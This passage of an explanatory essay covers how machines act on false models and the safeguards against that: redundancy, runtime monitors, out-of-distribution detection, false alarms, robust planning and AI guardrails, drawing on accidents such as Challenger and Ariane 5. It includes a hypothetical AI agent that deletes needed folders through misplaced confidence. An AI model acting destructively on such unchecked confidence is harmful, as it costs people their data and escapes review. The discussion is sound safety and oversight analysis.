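Engineers have often wrongly assumed that a system and its backup are independent. Thomas cites the space shuttle Challenger, which had a primary and a backup seal in each joint of its booster rockets. Cold weather and mechanical pressure affected both seals, and they failed together in 1986. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) quotes an account of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose main flight computer crashed shortly after launch. The rocket switched to its backup, which had crashed moments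 earlier for the same reason. The fault was in code left over from the Ariane 4 that the new rocket didn't need at that point in its flight.

Extra copies of a program give almost no protection against a mistake in it, and the cars in a driverless fleet all run the same software. Human drivers make mistakes too, but they don't share a program that could cause the same mistake in all of them. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Koopman on what happens when a power cut puts out all of a city's traffic lights. If 98% of the vehicles cope, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20 in trouble at once.

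Extra equipment can also cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke loose, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, for instance by using a harmless material or a simpler design. That is good advice where it applies, but an aircraft still needs to measure its airspeed.

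### Comparing what happened with what should have happened

A machine can also test its model through its own actions. It predicts what an action will do and then measures what happens. Suppose a train brakes, and its model predicts that it will lose 1 metre per second of speed every second. After four seconds it should be going 4 metres per second slower, but it has lost only 1:

discrepancy = |predicted change − observed change| = |4 − 1| = 3 metres per second

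If a train slows less than its controller predicted, something in the controller's model is false. The rails may be wet, the train may be heavier than the model allows, or the speed sensor may be faulty. The controller can brake harder and call for help without knowing which of these is the cause. Hakuto-R's software made a similar comparison but was programmed to treat any mismatch as a sensor fault. A mismatch is more useful as a reason to doubt the whole model.

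The observation used to test a model must not come from that model. Aboard the Royal Majesty, both positions came from dead reckoning, so the check missed the error. A constant error, like that of the Lion Air vane, also passes the test.

A runtime monitor is a program that makes such comparisons while the machine is working. Koopman (2018) recommends pairing a "doer", which may be a complicated learned system, with a simple "checker" that engineers build to a much higher standard. In a car, the doer might propose a path and the checker might reject any path that runs through an occupied space. Safety depends entirely on the checker, so the doer can be less trustworthy. Checking that a path avoids every detected object is much easier than planning a good path, but the checker doesn't help if the sensors miss an object.

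Engineers can use the same monitors in testing. Koopman describes a tool that alters messages on a vehicle's internal network, mixing strange values with normal ones, while a monitor checks for violations of stated rules.

### Limiting the harm from an undetected error

Some safeguards work without detecting the error. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink the ship.

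Limits on authority can reduce the damage from a mistaken model and help expose the mistake. The AI agent that is 99.9% sure each folder is scrap, when only 90% of such folders are, produces a net loss of 91,000 points if left alone with 1,000 folders. If it has to stop for a review after 20, the expected loss is 1,820 points. There is also an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that those 20 include at least one folder somebody needs, so the review has a good chance of exposing the problem. If the agent can only move folders to a bin that keeps them for a month, even those losses are mostly recoverable.

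A machine that detects a problem needs a safe default state to enter when it can no longer rely on its model. For a train this is usually standing still with the brakes on. Other machines have no such state, or have one that is safe only at certain moments. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described a reactor whose computer had instructions to hold everything as it was and sound an alarm if anything went wrong. The computer had just added catalyst and was beginning to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It held the water at a low flow, the reactor overheated, and some of the contents escaped.

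MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* analyses a similar reactor. One requirement it derives is that the computer must open the water valve within a set time of opening the catalyst valve. The hold-everything default breaks this requirement if an alarm comes after the catalyst valve opens but before the water valve does, so designers need to analyse the default state in the same way as every other action.

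### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Learned systems can use out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. One common method measures how close a new input is to the examples the system learned from:

1. Run the training examples through the network, and store the list of numbers it computes for each one just before it gives an answer.
2. Compute the same list for the new input.
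3. Measure the distance from this list to the stored ones, and note the distance to, say, the tenth nearest.
4. Compare that distance with a limit. Engineers choose the limit beforehand so that most ordinary inputs, often 95%, fall below it.
5. If the distance is above the limit, pass the case to a person or take a safe action.

For a system with a single input, the detector can compare each new value directly with the training values. The infection program, for example, was 99.9998% confident about a temperature of 45°C. If its training patients had temperatures between 36°C and 41°C, the detector would flag that reading because it is at least 4 degrees from every example. But it would not flag a patient at 39.5°C whose fever came from a new virus, because that temperature is within the training range even though its meaning has changed.

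The method can also fail on inputs that look very strange to a person. In 2025 Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued that the most popular detectors measure the wrong thing. A network trained to tell cats from dogs computes numbers useful for that task. An aeroplane may happen to produce numbers typical of a cat, so the detector classifies it as familiar. Li and colleagues found that larger networks and more data did not remove the problem.

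Detecting unfamiliar inputs also has mathematical limits. In 2021 Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. This is because every useful detector accepts some inputs, and a new situation might produce only those. A year later, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that a system cannot in general learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if they overlap with familiar ones, though it can under narrower conditions. The hallway thermostat is an extreme case of overlap, because a cold house and a warm but draughty one both produce a reading of 17.

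Detectors are still useful despite these proofs. If a car will encounter fog, night and broken cameras, a detector that recognises them is worth having, but its makers can't promise that it will recognise every other condition.

### The price of false alarms

Model mismatches are rare, so a monitor for them has the same trouble as a medical test in a ward where few patients are ill. Suppose 1 situation in 10,000 involves a model mismatch, and a monitor catches 95% of the mismatches and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other situations. In a million situations,

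correct alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 1%, are correct. People who receive a hundred false alarms for each real one soon stop paying attention. Thomas discusses a fault tree for aircraft collisions that includes the event "controller believes conflict alert is a false alarm". The tree doesn't include any causes of that belief, although earlier false alarms may well be one.

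The response an alarm triggers therefore matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. With these figures, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if a correct alarm prevents more than about 105 times the harm that a false one causes.

A second check can increase the share of alarms that are correct. If another monitor with the same error rates examines only the 10,094 alarms, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it confirms about 90 of the correct alarms and 100 of the false ones. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are then correct, but the system misses five more mismatches. As with the three sensors, the benefit depends on independence, and two monitors that learned from the same data may well make the same mistakes.

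### Planning for several possible worlds

A machine can also avoid committing itself to one model. In robust planning, it keeps a set *M* of models that might be true and chooses the action whose worst result is least bad:

best action = the action *a* that maximises the minimum, over every model *m* in *M*, of *V*(*a*, *m*)

Here *V*(*a*, *m*) is the value of taking action *a* if model *m* is true. Suppose a driverless car comes to a flooded road and can't tell how deep the water is.

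| Action | Value if shallow | Value if deep | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through | +10 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Turn back | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The robust choice is to turn back. A car that acted only on its most likely model would drive through whenever it judged the water more likely to be shallow than deep.

Taken literally, the rule would make the car turn back from every puddle, even if the chance of deep water were one in a billion. A common compromise is to plan for a range of probabilities. If *q* is the chance that the water is deep, driving through has an expected value of 10(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*, which falls below −5 when *q* is above about 1.5%. The car therefore turns back if it can't rule out a 2% chance of deep water, and drives on if it can rule out any chance above 1%.

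Robust planning protects a machine only against errors covered by its set of models. If Schiaparelli's planner had been robust only to radar faults, it would not have been prepared for the fault that occurred. Adding models helps, but each one tends to make the machine's plans more cautious, and somebody has to think of it first.

### Doyle's Catch

All these safeguards look good in a demonstration. Alderson and Doyle observed that with modern simulation tools "it is relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything", if conditions are idealised enough. Woods named this Doyle's Catch, after the control engineer John Doyle, and stressed the gap between a demonstration and a system that works in the real world.

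Alderson and Doyle explain why the gap is hard to close. They define a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a particular set of disturbances, so calling a machine "robust" without naming the disturbances conveys very little. A machine needs only a small part of its complexity to work in ideal conditions. Most of the rest handles disturbances, but it also creates new weaknesses, as backup systems in a large network may do when they fail.

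DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for people who test American military systems, warns that the performance of opaque AI components is unknown in untested scenarios. Tests can still provide some evidence about those scenarios. If a system handles 1,000 randomly chosen situations without a failure, its failure rate in situations of that kind is probably below 0.3%. Worden's *AI and World Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that a neural network's passing a test shows only that it passed that test. But the 0.3% estimate applies only if later situations come from the same mix, which a tester usually can't promise.

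### Who checks the checker?

Every safeguard described so far depends on another model. A vote among three sensors assumes that most of them work, and a check on braking assumes that the prediction was reasonable. If a monitor can also act on mistaken assumptions, it seems to need its own monitor, and so on without end.

Worden proposes that engineers enclose a neural network in a guardrail, an outer program that can veto its actions. To recognise harmful actions, the guardrail has to predict their consequences, including how people will react, so it needs a model of the social world as well as the physical one. He would build that model from conventional software so that people could understand it and prove things about it. But if the model of society were false, even a provable guardrail would act on the mistake, as the provable braking software did at Warsaw.

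The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, safeguards add complexity and so make further accidents more likely. Dulac and colleagues reply that he was thinking mainly of redundancy, and that many safeguards make a system simpler. For example, an agent without permission to delete files doesn't need a monitor to judge its deletions.

Engineers can also accept the regress and deny that it matters much. A check doesn't have to be right about everything. It only has to fail in different circumstances from the system it checks:

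chance of undetected error = chance that the model is false × chance that the check misses it *when the model is false*

If the model is false in 1 situation in 10,000 and the check misses 5% of those, an undetected error happens once in 200,000 situations. The check can be crude, and its own model can be false on other occasions. A rule that a lander can't be underground would have caught Schiaparelli's error because the rule doesn't depend on assumptions about parachutes or gyroscopes. Engineers can stop adding checks when the remaining risk is small enough, even if every check still relies on some assumption.

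This reply seems right, but the second probability in the formula is hard to know. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The programmers had worked separately but found the same parts of the problem difficult. So the most reliable way to make checks independent is to have them use different evidence, such as radar instead of gyroscopes. A second program that reads the same data is a much weaker safeguard.

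### Designing the person and the machine together

People can provide different evidence. In *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, Woods (2015) gives them the job of repairing the "context gap" between a machine's model and the world, and he thinks designers should plan from the start for how people will do this.

Woods's reason is that machines keep proving brittle, meaning that their performance collapses suddenly when events exceed what they can handle. He has argued this since 1987, and says that each time people have answered that the next advance in AI or control theory would solve the problem. If no machine can recognise all its own limits, somebody outside it must be able to see them coming and redirect it.

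Woods objects to dividing work by whether a person or a machine does each task better, because handing a task to a machine changes the person's job. It often gives her new work at the busiest moments, such as keeping track of what the machine is doing, even though designers expect it to free her attention. He would design the pair as one system, in which she can easily see what the machine is doing and change one part of it without switching everything off. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* recommends that companies treat misbehaviour by powerful, silent automation as a top-level failure in their risk analyses and tests, instead of handling each case as a separate design flaw.

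This fits the engineers' reply, because a supervisor who can observe the world independently is a check that fails differently from the machine. NORAD's officers could consult radars that bypassed the faulty display, and the nurses in Michigan could see their patients. The Royal Majesty's officers mostly watched a map that showed the same false position the autopilot was using, so they provided little independent check on it that evening.

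Supervision also takes time, which some machines don't allow. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so nobody could have corrected Schiaparelli during its descent. The guidebook for military testers notes that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety moves from its user to the people who design, build and test it. Where a person can still intervene, testers have little basis for judging how well the person and the machine will work together. According to the same guidebook, the Pentagon's measures of such teamwork are not yet comprehensive or mature.
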